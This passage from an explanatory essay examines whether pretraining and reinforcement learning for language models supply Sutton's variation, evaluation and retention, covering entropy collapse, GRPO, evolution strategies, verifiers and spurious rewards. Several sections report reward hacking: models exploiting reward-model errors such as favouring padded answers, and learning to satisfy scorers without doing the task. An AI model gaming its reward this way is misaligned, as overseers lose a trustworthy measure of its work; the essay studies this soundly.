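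Including Claude Code on his list is a larger concession, since Claude is a language model. One commenter thought it plainly contradicted his opening claim. Others replied that Claude Code is more than the model. It is a program that lets the model edit files, run commands and read the results, so the model can write code, run a test and try again if it fails. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) similarly argues that the three steps describe whole systems, in which a language model can supply the variation while a compiler or proof checker supplies the evaluation.

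That removes the contradiction, but Sutton does not say whether Claude Code qualifies because of the tests at run time or because of Claude's earlier reinforcement learning. If the tests are enough, a base model connected to the same tools would also qualify, although it would probably perform much worse, and post-training would be unnecessary for discovery. If the reinforcement learning is enough, Claude already contains discoveries before anyone connects it to a compiler. On either reading, the limitation applies to fewer systems than the opening of the talk suggests, because developers now routinely use both reinforcement learning and run-time tests.

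### The reply about pretraining, and the answer to it

The Hacker News commenter who thought Sutton's case fits only the pretraining era defined that era as GPT-1 to GPT-4. This is slightly off, because OpenAI had already used RLHF on GPT-4. A second commenter agreed that the talk seems to overlook RLVR, but doubted that Sutton was unaware of it and noted that RLVR can evaluate only a narrow range of things. A third compared combining a language model with RLVR and compiler feedback to how scientists propose, test and revise explanations.

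The most substantial answer came from a commenter, identified by The Context as porridgeraisin, who accepted that RLVR adds evaluation and retention but denied that it adds variation. On this view, reinforcement learning only shifts probability towards good responses that the base model could already produce. If the base model gives a response almost no probability, that response will almost never come up, so training will almost never reward it.

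If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, a proof with a probability of 1 in 100 per attempt will turn up about 8% of the time, so a long training run will have many chances to reinforce it. A proof with a probability of 1 in a billion will turn up in only about 8 of every billion groups of eight attempts, so in practice training will never find it.

The Context says this objection tightens Sutton's case and calls it the hardest evidence on his side, but cites no experiment. The objection is also quite different from Sutton's own. Sutton says that generative models already have variation, because their sampling is random, but lack evaluation. Porridgeraisin says that RLVR supplies the evaluation and that variation is missing. If Sutton is right about sampling and porridgeraisin is right about evaluation and retention, then RLVR meets all three of Sutton's conditions for discovery.

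The remaining part of the objection is that RLVR can discover only things the base model had a reasonable chance of producing. This could still be a severe limit, but experimental results conflict on whether it exists. One reason to doubt it is that each update changes the model that makes the next attempts, so a response that was very unlikely at the start of training can become more likely.

Porridgeraisin's own example supports the same argument. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, uses what the commenter calls an external planner to go beyond the language model's usual range. But language models write the changes that AlphaEvolve tries. The system around them scores the resulting programs, stores the promising ones and gives them back to the models as starting points for later rounds. This lets the models reach programs they would hardly ever write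 in a single attempt.

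## Variation: where new attempts come from in each stage

In language model training, variation can mean trying different weights or sampling different responses from one model. Sutton's worry that neural networks run out of variation is about the weights, whereas RLVR varies the responses. A training method can therefore have plenty of one kind of variation but too little of the other.

### Blind and informed variation

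In his 2026 talk, Sutton said that only the blind part of variation corresponds to discovery. A chess player who considers only three sensible moves has used her knowledge to rule out the rest. If she can't tell which of the three is best, her choice among them is still blind.

Simonton quantifies this idea using the variables from his creativity formula, where $p$ is the initial probability of an idea, $u$ its usefulness and $v$ the person's prior knowledge of that usefulness. He calls an idea blind to the extent that $v$ is close to 0, and defines the opposite, sightedness, as $s = puv$. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula is perfectly sighted, because the formula comes to mind at once, works, and is already known to work. An idea with $p = 0.5$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0.5$ scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness, so it is partly sighted and partly blind.

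Simonton's example of a nearly blind search is James Watson fitting together models of the four DNA bases. Watson knew that one of the four available combinations had to work, so each had a $v$ of about 0.25. A language model that solves a problem on a quarter of its attempts is in a similar position. Pretraining has narrowed its attempts to plausible ones, but the successful ones can't be identified until a checker runs. Heavily informed variation can therefore still have the blindness that Sutton requires, though less of it as the model gets better at the task.

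### Randomness in pretraining

Pretraining has several sources of randomness. Developers start the weights at small random numbers, because identical units would receive identical updates and never learn different things. They also shuffle the text, so different runs process it in different orders. Each update uses only a small batch of text, so its direction differs slightly from the one that all the text would give, a difference researchers call mini-batch noise. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds therefore end with different weights.

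However, the training algorithm follows a single path and does not test whether another batch would have produced a better network. Random initialisation comes closer to variation in Sutton's sense, because it gives the network a variety of units, and later updates strengthen those that happen to be useful. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that ordinary backpropagation has this randomness only at the start, and that the variety "gets used up" as training continues. He also said that following gradients is slow, because the weights move only in directions already known to help.

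The model's behaviour does not vary during pretraining, because the model never acts on its own samples. In the earlier example about the capital of France, even a model that strongly favoured "Lyon" would receive "Paris" as its next input, so it would learn nothing about what would have followed "Lyon". SFT on other people's examples works the same way. Pretraining gives the model the probabilities that make varied responses possible, but its responses vary only when someone samples from those probabilities.

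### Continual backpropagation

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested whether networks keep their ability to learn during long training. A network that loses plasticity gets worse at learning new things, which is different from forgetting old ones.

Their main test trains a network on thousands of tasks in a row. In each, it learns to tell apart two kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. One task might use cats and houses, and the next stop signs and school buses. The tasks do not get harder, so falling scores mean the network is learning less well. On early tasks, it classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which can learn only very simple rules, and with some settings it did worse. Across their experiments,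 the team found that many units had become inactive or similar to one another.

Continual backpropagation adds new random units throughout training. After each ordinary update, the algorithm revises a running measure of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $u$ is the unit's utility, $h$ its output and $w_k$ its outgoing weights. A unit with a weak output or weak connections has low utility. At a very low rate, the algorithm replaces the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero, so they do not change what the network already computes, and protects them from replacement until they have had time to become useful. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

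That experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and introduced five classes at a time. By the end, the network trained in the ordinary way was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch on all 100 classes. Continual backpropagation removed this loss of accuracy.

The team also trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, a standard RL algorithm also used for RLHF. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed every time. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps.

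According to the abstract, only algorithms that keep injecting diversity can maintain plasticity indefinitely, but the results only partly support this. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and adds no randomness, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It worked less well for the ant, because the weights became too small for the network to commit to good behaviour. The experiments show that ordinary training can lose plasticity and that adding new random units is one good remedy.

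It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The team used much smaller networks because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much. Pretraining also mixes its data, whereas these tests changed the task repeatedly, and the team says that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. The success of RL after pretraining shows that pretrained networks can still learn a good deal. The study therefore gives more support to Sutton's case about systems that must learn throughout their use than to any claim that a few stages of post-training lack variation.

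### Sampling attempts in post-training

In RLVR, the rollouts for one problem all start from the same prompt and diverge as soon as they draw different tokens. An early difference, such as starting a proof by induction instead of contradiction, can change the rest of the attempt. The current policy generates the attempts, and at the start of RL they depend heavily on what the base model learned.

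The earlier example of a rare proof follows a general formula. If a successful approach has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent rollouts contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Probability per attempt | Chance in 8 rollouts | Chance in 64 rollouts | Rollouts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% | 69 |
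| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 693 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 in a million | 64 in a million | About 693,000 |

Doubling the number of rollouts only about doubles the chance of seeing a rare approach. Raising the probability of its parts can help much more. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, each with an independent probability of 1 in 100, so the whole proof has a probability of 1 in a million. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 1 in 10, the proof's probability rises to 1 in 1,000, and its chance of appearing in eight rollouts grows about a thousandfold. The base model's starting probabilities therefore do not set a fixed limit on what RL can find, as long as the training problems include useful intermediate steps.

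Useful variation also disappears once a model has mastered a problem. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per problem and discarded problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. A model that succeeds 99% of the time produces both right and wrong responses in only 7.7% of groups of eight, the same as a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

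### How reinforcement learning uses up its own variation

As RL raises the probability of successful responses, it leaves less for the alternatives. Researchers measure the change with entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and about 0.06 when one has 99% and the other 1%. At zero entropy, every attempt at a problem would be the same.

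Some decline in entropy is a normal result of learning. In Simonton's account, once a person confirms a surprising idea, it becomes part of their expertise and comes to mind readily because they know it works. If entropy falls too quickly, though, the model may stop sampling approaches that have hardly been tested.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming without any measure to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The last two-thirds of training brought very little. They found that performance $R$ followed the curve

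$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, performance cannot rise above $b - a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted this curve to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. If the pattern held generally, extra computation would soon stop helping, which would count against RLVR as a case of the bitter lesson. Cui and colleagues caution that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and kinds of data.

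Their explanation concerns how likely a response was before training rewarded it. Under a simplified model of the training, the change in entropy from one update is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\log p_a,\; p_a A_a\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and $A_a$ is the advantage of choice $a$. Suppose a model uses one method 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, for an entropy of 0.33. If the common method scores better and rises to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If the rare method scores better and rises to 20%, entropy grows to 0.50. Entropy usually falls because a trained model's likeliest choices tend to be its better ones, especially on easy problems.

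Training a model to use tools can cause the same loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe entropy collapse with worse calibration, a poorer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Such a model has narrowed its attempts more than its knowledge justifies.

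### Attempts to preserve variation

A common remedy in older RL research is to reward entropy directly. When Cui and colleagues tried this, small bonuses had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. A carefully chosen bonus stabilised entropy without improving the results. A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, also stabilised entropy but made performance worse.

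Their own methods target the few tokens that cause most of the decline. In the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a few of these tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. The team compared both methods with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each attempt relative to its group's average. They also compared them with clip-higher, a change to GRPO that lets updates raise a token's probability further.

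| Method | Qwen2.5-7B average score | Qwen2.5-32B average score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher. The larger model gained more, with its score on the 2025 AIME contest rising from 16.2 to 30.8. This suggests that it had more good approaches to explore. These results are evidence that the early plateau is not a fixed limit of RLVR.

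Other remedies are less reliable. *STARE* (2026) reports that raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token, only delays the collapse. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, since entropy tends to be high at words that connect steps, such as "because" and "however", at points where a model checks its work, and in rare solutions. *STARE* warns that methods of this kind can give uncertain tokens too much weight and make training oscillate.

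However, more entropy does not always mean more useful variation. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six RLVR objectives at two model sizes and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. Failed attempts generally had higher token entropy than successful ones, and on questions with both kinds of attempt, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of 12 cases. Some of the entropy lost in training may therefore be confusion that was worth removing. A model that can phrase one proof in twenty ways could also have higher entropy than a model with two different proofs, although the second is more useful for search.

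Cui and colleagues fitted the same curve to three RL algorithms on one model, but entropy did not predict how the six objectives ranked in the later study. Their curve may therefore describe a family of similar methods well without being a general law of RL.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) create variation by changing the weights instead of relying on different token choices. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported the first successful use of the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Each update works as follows:

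1. Make $N$ copies of the model, each with a small random change $\epsilon_i$ to all the weights.
2. Run the copies on the training tasks and score their answers.
3. Convert the scores into $z_i$, which is positive for better-than-average copies and negative for worse ones.
4. Average the random changes, weighting each by its score, and move the original model in that direction:

$$\theta^+ = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

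Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. The individual changes are blind, because the algorithm draws them without information about which directions will help. ES also needs no backpropagation, which saves memory.

Sampling from copies of a model that differ from one another can make a rare success easier to find. Suppose two copies each solve a problem 10% of the time. One attempt from each gives a 19% chance of at least one success. If one copy instead succeeds 20% of the time and the other never does, the average success rate is the same, but the chance rises to 20%. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that differences in success rate between copies never reduce the chance of finding a success when the average stays the same. The updated model keeps this benefit only under further conditions.

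They also compared ES with GRPO using matched computation, with 32 changed copies of the model for ES and eight responses per problem for GRPO. They trained three models on easy school mathematics and a fourth, a small reasoning model, on harder problems. The table shows the average percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model | Before: 1 / 32 attempts | GRPO: 1 / 32 attempts | ES: 1 / 32 attempts |
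|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO did better with one attempt, while ES did better with 32. During training on school mathematics, GRPO sharply reduced the smallest Qwen model's entropy on separate science questions, while ES changed it only slightly. But the differences in the table are mostly small, and ES left the largest model slightly worse at solving problems on the first attempt. The team compared ES only with ordinary GRPO, so the results do not show whether ES would keep its advantage if GRPO were combined with a remedy such as KL-Cov. On the harder problems, using ES for the first half of training and GRPO for the second scored 52.3% with one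 attempt and 79.2% with 32, close to the better method's score in each case.

Blind changes to the weights also waste a lot of movement. ES moved the models about 41 to 44 times as far from their starting weights as GRPO did, yet Ba and colleagues could undo the smaller changes, which made up most of the total number, with little effect on performance. Larger models needed fewer random copies. After 300 updates, the gap in training reward between using 16 copies and 64 was 0.035 for a model with half a billion weights, but only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. Ba and colleagues suggest that larger pretrained models have more useful changes close to their starting weights. If so, even this blind search depends on pretraining for a good starting point.

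## Evaluation: what tells better from worse in each stage

A hundred varied attempts at a proof lead to a discovery only if something separates the correct ones from the rest. Sutton distinguishes two kinds of feedback in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with him and his doctoral supervisor, Andrew Barto. Instructive feedback gives the learner the right answer, while evaluative feedback, the kind reinforcement learning uses, rewards or penalizes what the learner did without revealing what it should have done.

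*Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, a set of course slides, distinguishes instructive feedback, which is the same whatever the learner did, from evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on what the learner did. By this test, the target in pretraining is instructive. If the next word in the text is "Paris", the target is "Paris" even if the model favoured "Lyon". The size of the correction depends on the model's prediction, but the loss never measures the quality of a response the model wrote.

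### Is a loss still an evaluation?

Rothschild objected that a label lets the training procedure measure and correct performance. Patel made a similar point in the Dwarkesh interview, describing next-token prediction as a kind of RL over a very short horizon.

For a single token, Patel is nearly right. Suppose the actual next token is $y$ and the model gives it probability $p_y$. The next-token loss moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \log p_y$, which raises the probability of $y$ . Now suppose the model instead sampled one token and earned a reward of 1 for matching $y$ and 0 for anything else. The basic RL update would on average be

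$$p_y \, \nabla \log p_y$$

The two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.05, the model would learn a twentieth as fast with RL on average, because it would have to guess "Paris" before it could earn a reward.

The comparison fails for longer responses. A model might continue the sentence with "the city of Paris", which is also true, but the loss penalizes "the" as a wrong prediction, just as it penalizes "Lyon". If the training text contains a published proof, the loss measures how well the model predicts that proof and can't reward the model for a shorter proof of its own. Sutton replied to Patel that predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens come next, so accurate prediction is not a goal in his sense.

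Sutton grants in the ACM interview that language models also use RL tools, both in RLHF and in the run-time processes that he thinks people mistakenly call "reasoning".

### Reward models and over-optimisation

The reward model in RLHF gives each response a score $r$, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that people would prefer response $a$ to response $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

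If $a$ scores two points higher, this probability is 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice people made, so it is 0.13 if they preferred $a$ and 2.13 if they preferred $b$. Training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons as well as possible. Adding ten points to every response's score would not change any of the probabilities, so the scores rank responses without establishing that any of them is good.

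Fitting the reward model is supervised learning. The next stage is evaluative, because the reward model scores the policy's own responses, but each score is only a prediction of what people would prefer.

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If people often preferred longer answers, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra text is padding. Early in training, responses usually improve as their scores rise. As the easy improvements run out, more of the gain in score comes from the reward model's mistakes.

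Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With RL, the large model's score approximately followed

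$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. Using a larger reward model or more comparisons delayed the decline.

Newer experiments show the same problem in reward models that score individual steps of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, training against a step-scoring reward model reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. In another, rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, so wording rather than reasoning produced much of the gain.

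### What verifiers can miss

RLVR avoids some of these problems by using a program to check the result. Each kind of check has its own blind spots, though.

An answer checker can reject "0.5" when the answer key contains "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers on mathematics questions, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The checkers rarely accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they can't detect when a right answer came from faulty reasoning.

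The answer key can also be wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 training examples that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the uncorrected set gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set.

Test suites more often have the opposite problem of accepting programs that fail on untested inputs. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell, with the largest drops between 19% and 29%.

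A proof checker such as Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its writer intended. An audit of five collections of formal problems found some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

These errors matter more when correct attempts are rare. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Suppose the same rates applied to a much harder problem, which a model solves on 10 of 1,000 attempts:

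| Checker | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | About 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model judge | About 8 | About 333 | 2.5% |

Someone looking for a new result would have to search through about 341 accepted attempts to find the eight correct ones. The same judge could still be useful in training. If $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong attempts it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct attempts it rejects, then correct attempts earn more reward on average by

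$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

For this judge, $J$ is about 0.5, half the value for a perfect checker. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out over many updates. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that results stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong answer labels, but some models were affected much less than others.

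Errors that follow a pattern are usually more harmful, because a model can learn to satisfy a scorer without doing the task.

### Written rubrics and model judges

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended RLVR to tasks that have no exact check, including questions in medicine and open-ended writing. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is close to DeepSeek's: a model scores each response against a written rubric. For a wedding speech, the rubric might give points for naming both partners, telling a story about them and lasting less than five minutes. If $c_i$ is 1 when the judge decides that a response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, a simple reward is

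$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric makes the standard explicit, but the judge may misapply a criterion, and the rubric may omit something important. For example, a dull speech could meet all three criteria above.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

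### Rewards grounded in consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton distinguish rewards based on human prejudgement from grounded rewards. Prejudgement reflects what a person thinks of an action before seeing its results. A grounded reward comes from what the action leads to, such as an exam result, a health measurement or the energy a building uses. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by rating a cake after eating it instead of judging it from the recipe.

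Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement keeps a system from discovering strategies that the people judging it don't appreciate. For example, professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 might be a mistake, so a reward based on their immediate opinion could have discouraged it. AlphaGo won the game, which supported the move.

The limit is looser than it may sound, since people can often recognise a good idea they could not have produced themselves. RLHF can therefore reward responses that are better than anything its raters would write, as long as the raters can tell which responses are better.

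RLHF is close to the prejudgement end, because raters normally read a response without acting on it. RLVR covers a wide range:

| Source of the reward | What determines the score | Could it reward something nobody knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model in RLHF | Predicted human preference | Yes, if people would recognise its value |
| Rubric and model judge | Criteria written in advance | Yes, if it meets the criteria |
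| Answer key | A match with a known answer | A new method, but not a new answer |
| Test suite | What happens when the program runs | A new program |
| Proof checker | Whether each step is valid | A new proof |
| Physical experiment | What happens in the world | A new fact about the world |

Test suites and proof checkers evaluate the consequences of a model's output, though only in a small, artificial setting, and people still choose the tests and theorems. An answer key, however accurate, can't confirm a solution to an open problem. Most RLVR in mathematics uses answer keys, so the model practises finding answers that someone already has, though what it learns may later help with open problems.

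### Random and wrong rewards

If evaluation is what makes RLVR work, then replacing the reward with noise should remove the benefit. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*, with a surprising result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with five different rewards in an otherwise identical set-up. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | When a response earned it | Gain after 300 updates, in percentage points |
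|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matched the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matched the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | It matched a label chosen because it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | At random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Format | It put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about quality, so evaluation can't explain that gain. Several of the misleading rewards helped other Qwen2.5 models, but they rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards.

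Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training with any of the misleading rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same instruction lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

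Random rewards could strengthen an existing habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never limits its rise. Clipping can therefore favour choices that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

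Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have questioned how much the model improved. They examined seven popular RL papers, including this one, and concluded that most had underestimated how well the original models could perform. Better prompts and settings would have produced some of the reported gains without training.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was pretrained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It reproduced none of the problems from a newer benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised answers, and traces it to particular layers of the network.

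Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to rule out memorization, and rewarded the model according to how close its answers were to the correct ones. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, and the trained model eventually outperformed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

Another weakness of the wrong-answer result is that some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels and removed 16.4% of them, mostly for this reason. A model trained on the remaining labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and no better than one trained with the format reward.

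Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, though they also cite experiments in which random rewards didn't consistently help. They argue that clipping makes a model more confident but doesn't by itself improve its answers.

The cause is still disputed, but a higher benchmark score after RLVR does not prove that the reward taught the model anything. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in ability. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence about evaluation because the model could not have memorised the answers. In that experiment, accurate rewards made a large difference.

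### Can a trained model evaluate its own output?

After training, a model usually runs without the reward model or checker. Patel pointed out to Sutton that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes write that its approach is wrong and start again. This is variation, evaluation and selective retention within a single response, even though the weights don't change. Sutton replied that such models aren't surprised by what happens and don't change because of it. His objection is more about learning from the outside world than about checking one's own work.

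Self-checking is most promising where a solution is easier to check than to find. Factoring 8,633 takes some work, but multiplying 89 by 97 confirms the answer at once. Post-training may also make models better at checking answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cites research in which reasoning models did this better than other models.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) tested feedback at run time by adding reward messages to the input of Qwen2.5-7B. Messages based on the majority of the model's own answers worked better than misleading ones. Even misleading messages beat the ordinary baseline, apparently because being told it was wrong helped the model reconsider questions it kept failing. On other questions, the model tended to reach the same conclusion when asked to revise, whatever the message. A model asked to check its answer can therefore reconsider it without judging it independently.

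Majority voting has a similar limitation. If a model gives the right answer on 60% of attempts, a vote over many attempts will almost always select it. But if the right answer appears on 1% of attempts and one wrong answer on 30%, the vote will almost always select the wrong one. Voting can make a model more reliable on problems it usually solves, but it discards the rare correct answers that matter most for discovery.

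These signals also become less dependable when training optimises them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* used a model's certainty and its majority answers as rewards in experiments with about a thousand problems. Prolonged training collapsed when certainty was the reward, while the majority-answer reward rose sharply before performance fell.

Judging without an answer key is least reliable on difficult problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. It also caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. A model that checks its own work may also miss more of its mistakes as it improves, unless it can run a program, use a proof checker or observe what happens in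 the world.

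## Selective retention: how what worked is kept

Selecting good attempts has a lasting effect only if they change what the model writes later. Training makes that change by updating the weights, and the updates in pretraining and RL look almost the same when written as equations.

### Two updates

For one token of text, pretraining moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

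which makes the token $x_t$ more probable. RL uses the policy gradient, which for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $y$ is a rollout sampled from it, and $A$ is the advantage, or how much better the rollout scored than a baseline. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out two ways this kind of training differs from supervised training. It uses responses from the model itself, and it usually gives poor responses a negative advantage, which makes them less likely.

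The size of the pretraining update depends partly on the model's own prediction, but which token goes up depends only on the text. The network gives every token a score, called a logit, just before it outputs probabilities. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05 and "Lyon" 0.60, and the text contains "Paris". The gradient then pushes the logit of "Paris" up by 0.95 and that of "Lyon" down by 0.60. If the text had contained "Lyon", it would have pushed the logit of "Lyon" up by 0.40 and that of "Paris" down by 0.05.

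*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, puts several training methods into one formula. The methods differ in where the response comes from and in the number that multiplies its gradient.

| Method | Source of the response | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Examples that people selected | Always 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model as it stood after SFT | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
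| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current policy | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| GRPO | The current policy | The advantage, with a correction for any KL penalty |

Pretraining belongs with SFT in this table, since its multiplier is also always 1.

### GRPO with eight attempts

PPO, the older RL algorithm, usually needs a second network about as large as the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, saves that expense by comparing several attempts at the same problem. With eight attempts, one round works like this:

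1. The current policy writes eight solutions.
2. A checker gives a reward of 1 to the two correct solutions and 0 to the six wrong ones.
3. The training program calculates the average reward, 0.25, and the standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.
4. It turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

5. Each correct solution gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$.
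6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones, with clipping to limit the change.
7. The updated policy writes the next group.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises that the advantage is therefore entirely relative. The same correct solution gets a larger advantage when the other attempts in its group failed.
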